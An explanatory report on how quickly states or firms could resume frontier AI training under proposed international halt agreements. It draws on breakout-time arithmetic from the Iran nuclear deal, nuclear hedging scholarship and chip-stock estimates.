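# Breakout time under an AI agreement: how fast restrained states and firms could resume frontier development

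## What an AI agreement would restrain, and what breakout time measures

Breakout time is how long a state or firm would need to get from what an agreement permits to what it forbids, once it decides to. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it means the time a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal aimed for about a year. Researchers who draft possible agreements to halt or cap the most advanced AI have borrowed the idea, because most parties would still have their chips, data centres, code and trained people after signing. How long restraint lasts would depend partly on how fast one party could start again and whether the others would notice in time to respond.

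No binding agreement of this kind exists, so nobody has measured a breakout time for AI. Existing figures come from proposals, scenarios and arithmetic.

### How developers make a frontier model

A large language model is essentially a list of hundreds of billions of numbers or more, called weights. In pre-training, a program has the model predict each next fragment of enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights slightly after every error. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes pre-training as the most expensive and time-consuming stage of the work, when the model acquires its basic abilities.

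Further training, usually called post-training, follows. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems or coding, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Because post-training starts from existing weights, anyone who holds a model's weights can keep improving it without repeating pre-training. An agreement that covered only pre-training would not restrict this.

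Compute means the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total for a large model has 25 or more digits. Running a finished model for its users, called inference, often uses the same kinds of chip as training, which is one reason a halt to training would leave so much hardware in place. Because chips differ in speed, policy writers count them in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

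### Two proposals

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff believe that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt AI development, possibly for decades, before it reaches superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

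Their main instrument is a limit on the size of training runs. Signatories could not train any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives a tighter ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. An earlier version of the text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, counts any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, so a signatory could not freely continue training its best existing model.

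These are low limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and both were some way behind the frontier. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The coalition would let people keep using such models but would not let anyone train them again.

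A second limit concerns chips. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a set that cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. The earlier draft rates one H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. At that rate, an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips running continuously would need about two years to train a new model with 10^24 FLOP, and about 73 days to reach the post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. On these numbers, the draft guards much better against training a large new model than against further work on an existing one.

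The remaining articles cover the chip supply chain, restrictions on research and researchers, short-notice inspections, and withdrawal, which requires 12 months' notice. Scher and colleagues concede that methods for detecting hidden violations do nothing against a state that breaks the rules openly. In that case, the coalition would rely on sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action.

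In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, which describes a "Plan A" that the group recommends rather than predicts. In this scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a personal account by a contributor, explains how the plan would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side can audit. The group estimates the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to get ready.

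Development then continues under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. They pause only in the mid-2030s, at systems about as able as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on making superintelligence safe. Semafor's summary of the plan as a temporary pause of frontier research is fair but leaves out the years of managed growth before the pause. Because of that growth, a violator under Plan A would start from just below the ceiling, with far more chips in the country, and preventing a breakout would depend almost entirely on the audits. Under the MIRI draft, a violator in 2035 would start from roughly the models of the year the treaty took effect, plus whatever progress had slipped past the restrictions.

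### Breakout, sneakout, latency and hedging

In a breakout, in the strict sense, a government openly expels or ignores the inspectors and uses its declared data centres for forbidden work. In a sneakout, it keeps those sites compliant and develops the forbidden capability at undeclared ones. A government that breaks out can use everything the country has, but the other parties know about it almost at once. One that sneaks out can use only resources that were never counted, and must go unnoticed for a long time to succeed. Analysts also use "breakout time" loosely for both, which causes considerable confusion.

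Latency, which makes breakout possible, means having the people, equipment and knowledge to build a forbidden capability without having built it. Any state that kept large data centres for inference under the MIRI draft would be latent, whether or not it intended to be. A state hedges when it keeps this latency on purpose, in case restraint fails. Inspectors can partly measure latency by counting chips, but hedging depends on motive, and a government might keep the same chips only to sell AI services.

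Catch-up time is how long a follower that never stopped development would need to reach a leader that did. It applies to states and groups the agreement does not bind, so unlike breakout, it does not require anyone to break a promise. The response window is the part of the breakout or catch-up time in which other parties can still detect what is happening and act on it with some effect. If breakout takes a year and the work goes undetected for ten months, the window is two months, less any time governments spend arguing about the evidence.

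### Four things a breakout figure has to state

Two of these proposals give similar figures for different scenarios. Scher and colleagues write that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calculates that a country that hid 1.5% of its compute would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI at a runaway pace) and a decisive advantage over its rivals.

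The two figures both use the word "decade" but describe different cases. The MIRI figure is for a country that starts without chips or factories and has to build both, so secrecy matters little. The other is for a country that starts with hidden chips and trained staff and must stay hidden throughout. Neither covers the case that most worries critics of a lenient treaty, in which a great power still has its whole stock of chips and seizes it openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that because their plan lets the chips survive, breakout time may be too short for anyone to intervene. They are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce would be enough, but they give no number.

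A breakout time means little unless its author specifies who breaks out, from what starting point, to what end point, and whether openly or in secret. A state can take over every data centre on its territory, while a firm has only its own, and its government may shut it down. The starting point includes model weights, code and staff as well as chips, and how much of this is usable depends on whether the breakout is open or secret. People most often leave the end point vague, though the choice of end point can change the breakout time by a factor of a thousand.

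Take an invented state with 10,000 H100-equivalents in a declared data centre, and with data, code and engineers ready. It decides to break out openly and gives the whole site to one run. At half the chips' peak speed, the utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume when they cost training runs, simple division gives these times:

| End point | FLOP | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exceed the MIRI draft's post-training limit | 10^23 | under 6 hours |
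| Exceed its ban on training | 10^24 | a little over 2 days |
| Complete a run at the scale GPT-4 was the first to pass | 10^25 | about 23 days |
| Complete a run ten times larger | 10^26 | nearly 8 months |

Every row has the same actor, starting point and degree of openness. Even so, a critic could truthfully quote two days to argue that the treaty is worthless, while a defender could quote eight months. Real projects would take longer than any of these times because engineers run experiments first and some large runs fail.

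The first two rows mark legal violations that would do little harm by themselves, since a 10^24 FLOP run is smaller than the one behind DeepSeek-R1. The draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, but the table has no row for it. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, which is why they set the limits so low. The draft therefore uses a FLOP count as a stand-in for superintelligence. Under the earlier version, unauthorised training above the limits is legally presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. That rule is sensible for inspectors, who cannot wait for proof, but it doesn't help estimate how many months lie between the first violation and the danger.

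### The position at the end of 2026

No agreement in force resembles either proposal, but people with some power over the pace of AI development now say they want it slower. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories wrote that such tools did not yet exist. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September. The accord that the White House reached with leading AI companies later that month is voluntary.

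After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the US and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese text to "AI". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither the announcements nor Bessent's account of the dialogue mentions limiting training or counting chips.

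Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, and that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Those rules have legal force, but they are one country's export controls and commit neither government to restraining its own development.

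The nearest thing to actual restraint is a pause by one company. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the firm would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reports that smaller internal research continues and that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is unhappy with its progress on security. Anthropic keeps its chips, staff and plans, so it could resume at any time, and its breakout time is close to zero. Resuming would not break an agreement, because the firm has promised nothing to a rival or a government.

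Amodei wants Congress to make restraint compulsory. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors and deliberate pacing of the strongest models. According to the Chinese version of the UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与"上限"限制*, a lab could not use a significantly stronger new model to develop the next one during an initial period of 60 to 90 days. The law might also cap compute, or forbid training beyond a given capability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers a capability threshold and would let a regulator set it.

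OpenAI's leaders replied within hours with a proposal for an adjustable ceiling on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They would track it partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. OpenAI's leaders also left open who would enforce the ceiling. A private pact between competitors might be illegal as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress about this. Neither company has yet named a numerical limit, so no one can work out a breakout time for either proposal.

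## Nuclear latency, hedging and the one-year margin in the Iran deal

Breakout time for uranium is simple to calculate. Physicists know how much work it takes to enrich each kilogram, and inspectors can count the centrifuges if the government lets them in. Much of the argument over the Iran deal was about which numbers to use in the calculation.

### How enrichment gives a breakout figure

Less than 1% of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that splits easily enough to use in reactors and bombs. Almost all the rest is the slightly heavier U-238. Enrichment raises the share of U-235 by removing U-238, usually by spinning uranium gas in a long series of centrifuges. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's a primer on uranium enrichment, as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026), power reactors typically use uranium enriched up to 5%, and weapons grade starts at about 90%.

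The calculation needs a target amount of material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, uses a "significant quantity", which its 2022 safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of U-235, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. The figure allows for manufacturing losses, and some bomb designs need less.

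Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). To turn a mass F of feed into a mass P of product and a mass W of waste, the work is

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), with V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x)),

where p, w and f are the shares of U-235 in the product, the waste and the feed. V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as a mixture gets purer in either direction, so the formula charges for the amount of sorting. The physicist Richard Garwin put it into a spreadsheet that accompanies the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*. With 0.4% of U-235 left in the waste, a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 170 SWU from natural uranium, 63 SWU from uranium at 3.67%, and 18 SWU from uranium at 19.75%. From 60%, the same formula gives about 4.4 SWU.

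Breakout time is the separative work still needed, divided by the separative work the machines can do in a year.

Iran's oldest centrifuge, the IR-1, nominally does about 1 SWU a year. The pre-deal figures in the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* imply about 0.79 in practice. The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, let Iran enrich with 5,060 of these machines, which at 0.79 SWU each would do about 4,000 SWU a year. Simple division then gives the time to one bomb's worth of material from different starting points:

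| Starting material | Uranium needed at the start | Work to reach 28 kg at 90% | Share of the work already done | Time with the deal's 5,060 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 8,000 kg | 4,730 SWU | none | 14 months |
| Reactor fuel (3.67%) | 760 kg | 1,760 SWU | 63% | 5 months |
| Research-reactor fuel (19.75%) | 130 kg | 490 SWU | 90% | 45 days |
| Iran's most enriched stock (60%) | 42 kg | 120 SWU | 97% | 11 days |

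Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early because that is when most of the U-238 is removed. A bomb's worth of material starts as 8,000 kg of natural uranium, of which more than 7,200 kg has been discarded as waste by the time the rest is reactor fuel. Going from 60% to weapons grade removes only another 14 kg. Uranium at 60% has therefore already had nearly all the work needed to reach 90%, although the percentages suggest it is only two-thirds of the way there.

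The deal also let Iran keep 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas, which holds about 203 kg of uranium, enough for roughly a quarter of a bomb. Using up that stock and making the rest of the bomb's material from natural uranium would take about 3,940 SWU, or almost exactly a year at 4,000 SWU a year. If every IR-1 managed its nominal 1 SWU a year, it would take a little over nine months. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* puts breakout time under these limits at more than a year, which is defensible only if the machines perform as they had in the past or worse.

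### Why negotiators chose a year

Before the deal, Iran's estimated breakout time was two or three months. The deal's twelve-month margin, which physics did not dictate, had to cover the time needed for inspectors to detect a violation, for governments to argue about it, and for sanctions or military action to work.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated these delays shortly before the deal in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. If Iran broke the rules openly, he expected inspectors to notice within about two weeks and the agency's board to need another week or two for formal action. If Iran hid the work, inspectors would rely on environmental samples, which would take at least two months to produce the first laboratory results. Taking further samples to check those results and hearing Iran's explanations would add at least another month.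 He estimated that this left three or four months to act. Using press reports of 6,500 centrifuges, he calculated a breakout time of seven to nine months, and he asked what assumptions Washington had used to reach a year. With a full year, the same delays would leave about nine months, so the negotiators mostly gained extra time to respond.

The IAEA plans its ordinary inspections worldwide by similar reasoning. It starts from conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. It estimates seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for their compounds, such as oxides, one to three months for material still inside spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. All four are worst-case estimates, which assume that the state has the conversion plants ready, has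 rehearsed the process, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part of the weapon.

An earlier edition of the IAEA glossary, from 2001, bases inspection targets on these times. Inspectors should be able to detect the removal of one significant quantity within a month if it is fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, within three months if it is in spent fuel, and within a year if it is low-enriched or natural uranium. The agency may relax these goals for a country in which it has found no sign of undeclared activity. The one-month goal is too long for uranium metal. A state that removed the metal could have bomb parts in ten days, about three weeks before an inspector who just met the goal would detect the removal.

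### What the year left out

The figure covers only the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade gas for one bomb. Iran would then have to convert the gas to metal, machine it, and assemble a device that works. The Washington Institute reports that some think this would take two years and others think Iran may already have done most of it. The calculation also left out plutonium, the other route to a bomb. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains that Iran had not finished the reactor that would have produced it. Under the deal, Iran agreed to redesign that reactor so that it would produce only a little plutonium, of poor quality for weapons.

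Secret sites were a more serious omission. The enrichment formula also applies to a hidden plant, but outsiders would not have the numbers to put into it. Heinonen called secret enrichment the hardest violation to detect, partly because Iran had never let the IAEA verify that its declarations were complete. He noted that Russia's centrifuge programme ran for years without detection, and that Syria's reactor and North Korea's advanced centrifuge plant were also surprises. In the terms of an AI agreement, the one-year figure measured breakout but gave almost no information about sneakout.

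Critics also questioned whether Iran's uranium stock would stay as small as the one-year estimate assumed. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) quotes the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser, who call low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work". With several thousand centrifuges running, the nominal year depended heavily on limiting that stock. Heinonen had reason to doubt that Iran would do so. Under the interim agreement of 2013, its stock of 3.5% gas should have been below 7.5 tonnes, but no IAEA report since had shown it below that level. He called this a "creep-out", in which a state gradually exceeds a limit without ever breaking it dramatically.

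The limits also had end dates. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* quotes President Obama's admission that by years 13 to 15 breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero". According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2016), Iran could expand its work on advanced centrifuges after year eight, add them in large numbers in years 11 to 13, and apparently build them without restriction after that. The arithmetic supports the critics. Iran's IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges each do an estimated 3 to 5 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them could produce enough material for a bomb from natural uranium in two to four months. Defenders could answer that the 300 kg cap on Iran's enriched uranium lasted 15 years, which would have kept the enrichment work needed for a bomb high for a while after Iran's capacity began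 to grow.

The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* argues more generally that breakout estimates often rest on worst cases and vary with assumptions that public data cannot settle. This seems fair, though an estimate that is too pessimistic is more useful to a government planning its response than one that is too optimistic.

### After the United States withdrew

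President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018. Iran then installed more centrifuges and enriched past the 3.67% limit. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (2020) put breakout time in late February 2020 at 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. An analysis in The Cipher Brief (2022) estimated Iran's operating capacity in September 2022 at 16,600 SWU a year, about four times what the deal had allowed. Iran also began enriching to 60%. At the 2022 capacity, the formula gives under three days to turn 42 kg of that material into a bomb's worth at 90%. Real plants take longer because operators have to reconnect their centrifuges and let the process settle. *Iran's nuclear stockpile* (Winkie, 2026) quotes the former US intelligence analyst Eric Brewer, who estimates "days to weeks" for a working plant.

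In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites over 12 days. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. They did not remove Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60%, which the IAEA put at 440.9 kg when the bombing began. That is enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The day before the first strike, Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to The Straits Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, diplomats say the plant is in a tunnel network that the bombs left largely undamaged.

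Before the strikes, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could produce the material and build a weapon in three to six months. Afterwards they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say* reports that they have not changed it since, despite the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. These figures include building the bomb, so they are not comparable with the deal's one-year margin, which covers only producing the material, although news coverage easily confuses the two. The strikes lengthened the time needed to produce the material because they left Iran with fewer centrifuges, but uranium already enriched to 60% needs little further enrichment. Even a plant a tenth the size of the one the deal allowed could use it to produce enough material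 for a bomb in less than four months.

US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials argue that attacks on Iranian air defences have also reduced the danger, since Iran could no longer protect its sites if it rushed for a weapon. If they are right, these attacks did not change breakout time but let other governments do more within it.

Those governments have little chance of measuring the weeks. Before June 2025, IAEA staff inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, wrote that the agency could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that the agency cannot locate the stock of uranium enriched to 60% or another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. Inspectors have never entered the Isfahan enrichment plant, according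 to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it has, because the IAEA lost track of them when the deal collapsed.

The Siasat Daily's *Does Iran still need nuclear weapon after Hormuz leverage?* describes a June memorandum in which Iran agreed to dilute its enriched uranium, but by November talks on nuclear limits had still not properly begun. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).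 The episode exposes a weakness in relying on force to back up a breakout margin, because the strikes that destroyed centrifuges also ended the access that let outsiders estimate what was left.

### Latency and hedging as policy

Iran insists it has never sought a bomb, and US intelligence agencies and the IAEA say it halted its warhead work in 2003. Yet every other country that has enriched uranium to 60% has gone on to build weapons. Political scientists have spent two decades trying to describe states in this position.

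Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002), a study of countries that turned back from nuclear weapons programmes, made hedging a standard term. It defines hedging as a national strategy of keeping, or at least appearing to keep, a workable option to acquire nuclear weapons fairly quickly, within a few weeks to a few years, using the country's own technical capacity. A government may get much of the benefit if its rivals merely believe it has this option.

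Vipin Narang's *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) and his later book *Seeking the Bomb* treat hedging as one of four ways states pursue nuclear weapons. Sprinters build openly and as fast as they can, hiders build in secret, and sheltered pursuers build under the protection of a great power that prefers to ignore the program. Hedgers stop short of building. Narang sorts them by how deliberate they are. A technical hedger only has the capability, an insurance hedger keeps it in case an ally's protection fails, and a hard hedger does much of the preparation but holds off on the decision to build. On this view, predicting breakout requires watching a state's alliances as well as its centrifuges.

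In *Atomic Leverage* (2017) and *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe argues that a state using nuclear latency to extract concessions must persuade others that it could build a bomb, and that it will refrain if they make concessions. This works best at an intermediate level of capability, because a state with too little can't make a believable threat, while a state close to a weapon can't make a believable promise, since it may already have decided to build one. Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium may have served partly as a bargaining chip, though the bombing suggests that Iran had gone well past the most useful level.

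Japan is the standard example of a hedger and Levite's clearest case. It has an enrichment plant, a long-delayed plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and a large stock of extracted plutonium. The government reported owning about 44 tonnes at the end of 2023, with almost 9 tonnes in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The plutonium in Japan alone amounts to more than a thousand of the IAEA's "significant quantities" of 8 kg each. A 1969 Japanese foreign ministry policy paper recommended not possessing nuclear weapons for the time being but keeping the economic and technical potential to make them. Japan has nevertheless stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepted thorough inspections, and relied on the American nuclear guarantee.

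Some scholars doubt that this is a strategy at all. Jacques Hymans argued in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* (2011) that so many Japanese institutions can block a change in nuclear policy that a rapid turn to weapons would be very hard. If he is right, breakout estimates based on Japan's plutonium overstate how close it is to a bomb, because they start from the decision to build one, and reaching that decision might take longer than the engineering.

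### Whether latency protects a state

Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, in *Almost Nuclear* (2015), built a dataset of enrichment and plutonium-extraction plants around the world from 1939 to 2012. They counted a state as latent if it had developed the capacity to make bomb material. Thirty-one countries met that definition, and only 10 of them went on to acquire nuclear weapons. In their statistical analysis, latent states were less likely than others to be the target of militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to war.

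In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark found little sign that latency reliably brings a state the advantages people associate with finished weapons, and they stressed the hostile attention it can attract. Fuhrmann's later book, *Influence Without Arms* (2024), reports evidence that latency can strengthen deterrence and influence but can also provoke conflict and arms races.

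These studies can't settle the matter by themselves, because states do not acquire enrichment plants at random. A government that feels threatened has more reason to build one, which could make latency look dangerous, while several latent states, including Japan, are protected by American alliances, which could make latency look protective. Researchers can control for alliances and past disputes, but having only 31 cases limits how finely they can divide the data. Iran is a clear example of latency inviting attack, but one example proves little about the average. It does fit the pattern Volpe's argument would predict, in which the danger grows as a state's breakout time falls towards zero. Thomas Schelling raised a related worry, that disarmed states able to rearm would race to do so in a crisis.

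### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison note that AI is a general-purpose technology and would be harder for inspectors to detect, that private firms do much of the work, and that people disagree about the risks. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it supplies concepts and shows which policies would not carry over.

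The concepts of latency and hedging apply well to AI because data centres, like enrichment plants, have ordinary commercial uses. The breakout calculation also has the same structure, with chips in place of centrifuges, FLOP in place of separative work, and an existing model in place of partly enriched uranium.

The IAEA's practice of basing inspection frequency on conversion time is also useful for AI, where it would require continuous monitoring. The hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips could exceed the MIRI draft's post-training limit within hours and reach the scale of GPT-4 within a month, so a monthly visit could miss both.

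The nuclear breakout calculation ends at 25 kg of U-235, a figure based on weapons physics. AI has no equivalent threshold, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system takes, and the amount falls as methods improve. Iran no longer has the uranium it ships abroad, but a laboratory that hands over a model's weights may still have a copy. IAEA inspectors weigh nuclear material and compare the result with the records, and no equivalent check exists for model weights.

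The most important difference is in the rate of work, the denominator of the breakout-time fraction. Enriching uranium to 60% reduces the work that remains but doesn't make the centrifuges run faster. A capable AI model also reduces the remaining work, but it can speed up the rest by writing code, tuning training runs and helping researchers choose experiments. If a forbidden capability is 12 months away at today's pace, and the pace rises by 50% after each quarter of the work, the four quarters take 3 months, 2 months, 40 days and 27 days, a little over 7 months in total.

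The speed-up in this example is invented, and the true figure is disputed. If researchers already have more ideas than chips to test them on, better AI assistants would help much less, and the comparison with enrichment would hold up better than it seems. But if the effect is large, a treaty that sets its ceiling close to the danger shortens breakout time in two ways, because a violator starts with less distance to cover and has better tools for covering it. This is one reason some advocates of an AI pause ask for a margin of two or three years, rather than the one year in the Iran deal.

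## Chips and data centres that remain in place

The breakout calculation for chips is simpler than the one for uranium:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at peak, but no large run sustains that rate, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At half of peak, one H100 does about 4 × 10^19 FLOP a day, or 1.6 × 10^22 a year. The table's power figures are based on about a kilowatt per chip. Its last column is for a run fifty times the scale that GPT-4 was the first to pass.

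| Chips in the run | Power | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 4 years | 40 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 23 days | 8 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2 days | 23 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 6 hours | 2 days | 4 months |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW | 33 minutes | 6 hours | 12 days |

The top row is the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

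The table's inputs are debatable within limits. Scher and colleagues base their estimates of training runs on 8-bit arithmetic, which stores numbers less precisely and lets an H100 work about twice as fast. Using that speed would halve all the times in the table, while reaching only a quarter of peak speed would double them. The choice of end point matters far more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which limit training compute, with ceilings ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Crossing the lowest ceiling within a year would take about 63 H100s, and crossing the highest would take about 63,000.

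Developers also usually spend more compute on the experiments that lead up to a large run than on the run itself, and they seldom publish the ratio. If the experiments took twice as much compute as the final run, and the same 100,000 chips did both, the four months in the table would become nearly a year. A violator who repeated a recipe it already knew could skip many of the experiments, so the added time depends on how much code and know-how survived the agreement.

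The division also assumes that all the chips work as one machine. Chips in different places can train a model together, but they have to exchange updates over links much slower than those inside a data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, nevertheless worry about a state that combines many separate clusters, each with 5,000 chips and drawing about 6 MW. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised run has reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used specialised AI chips. The small scale may partly reflect a lack of need, since a company that can afford a frontier run can usually afford a data centre to do it in. A government that was afraid to put its chips in one place would have a much stronger reason to solve the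 problem.

### How much compute there is, and who has it

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that the leading chip designers have produced about 20 million H100-equivalents in total. This includes chips that have since failed.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a particular company. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million to other owners, some of them smaller companies and some unknown. However, an inspector who knows which company owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify sites that hold about 15% of the world total, or some 3 million chips. It looked only for large sites that public sources could confirm, so a determined search would find at least 15%.

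China's share is harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, by adding up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and compute that Chinese firms rent through the cloud. The median is about 14% of the world's stock. A breakout estimate should probably exclude the rented compute, because foreign cloud companies can cut off Chinese customers and China's government can't seize data centres in other countries.

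Even if only half of the 2.8 million chips were in China, together they could do 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about eight days. China could not combine them into one training run at short notice, and most would be busy with inference when the order to break out came. But the number of chips would probably not be the constraint for a great power breaking out openly, at least for training runs of that size.

The stock also keeps growing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in a podcast interview summarised and excerpted by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if an agreement collapsed after some years of permitted construction, the parties might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they signed. A four-month run would shrink to twelve days for an actor with ten times its original compute, or to little more than one day with a hundred times. Under such an agreement,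 breakout time falls every year even if everyone complies. Plan A proposes that governments destroy the data centres built after the deal if it breaks down. That would restore the original margin only if they carried out the demolition during a crisis.

### Chips that nobody has counted

Plan A estimates that a search would locate 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in data centres too large to hide. Some of these use as much electricity as a power station produces. Investigators would trace the other chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures most advanced chips. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large sites that governments could declare.

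The missing 1.5% of today's stock would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If they could work together at half of peak performance, they would complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about eleven weeks. In Plan A, the deal starts in the late 2020s, when the stock will be larger. If it were five times larger by then, 1.5% would be 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the same run would take about two weeks.

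The figure from public evidence is less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, leaving about a million, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Governments could trace more chips than a research institute could, because they can demand sales records. But a state that planned to cheat would have had time to prepare before it signed.

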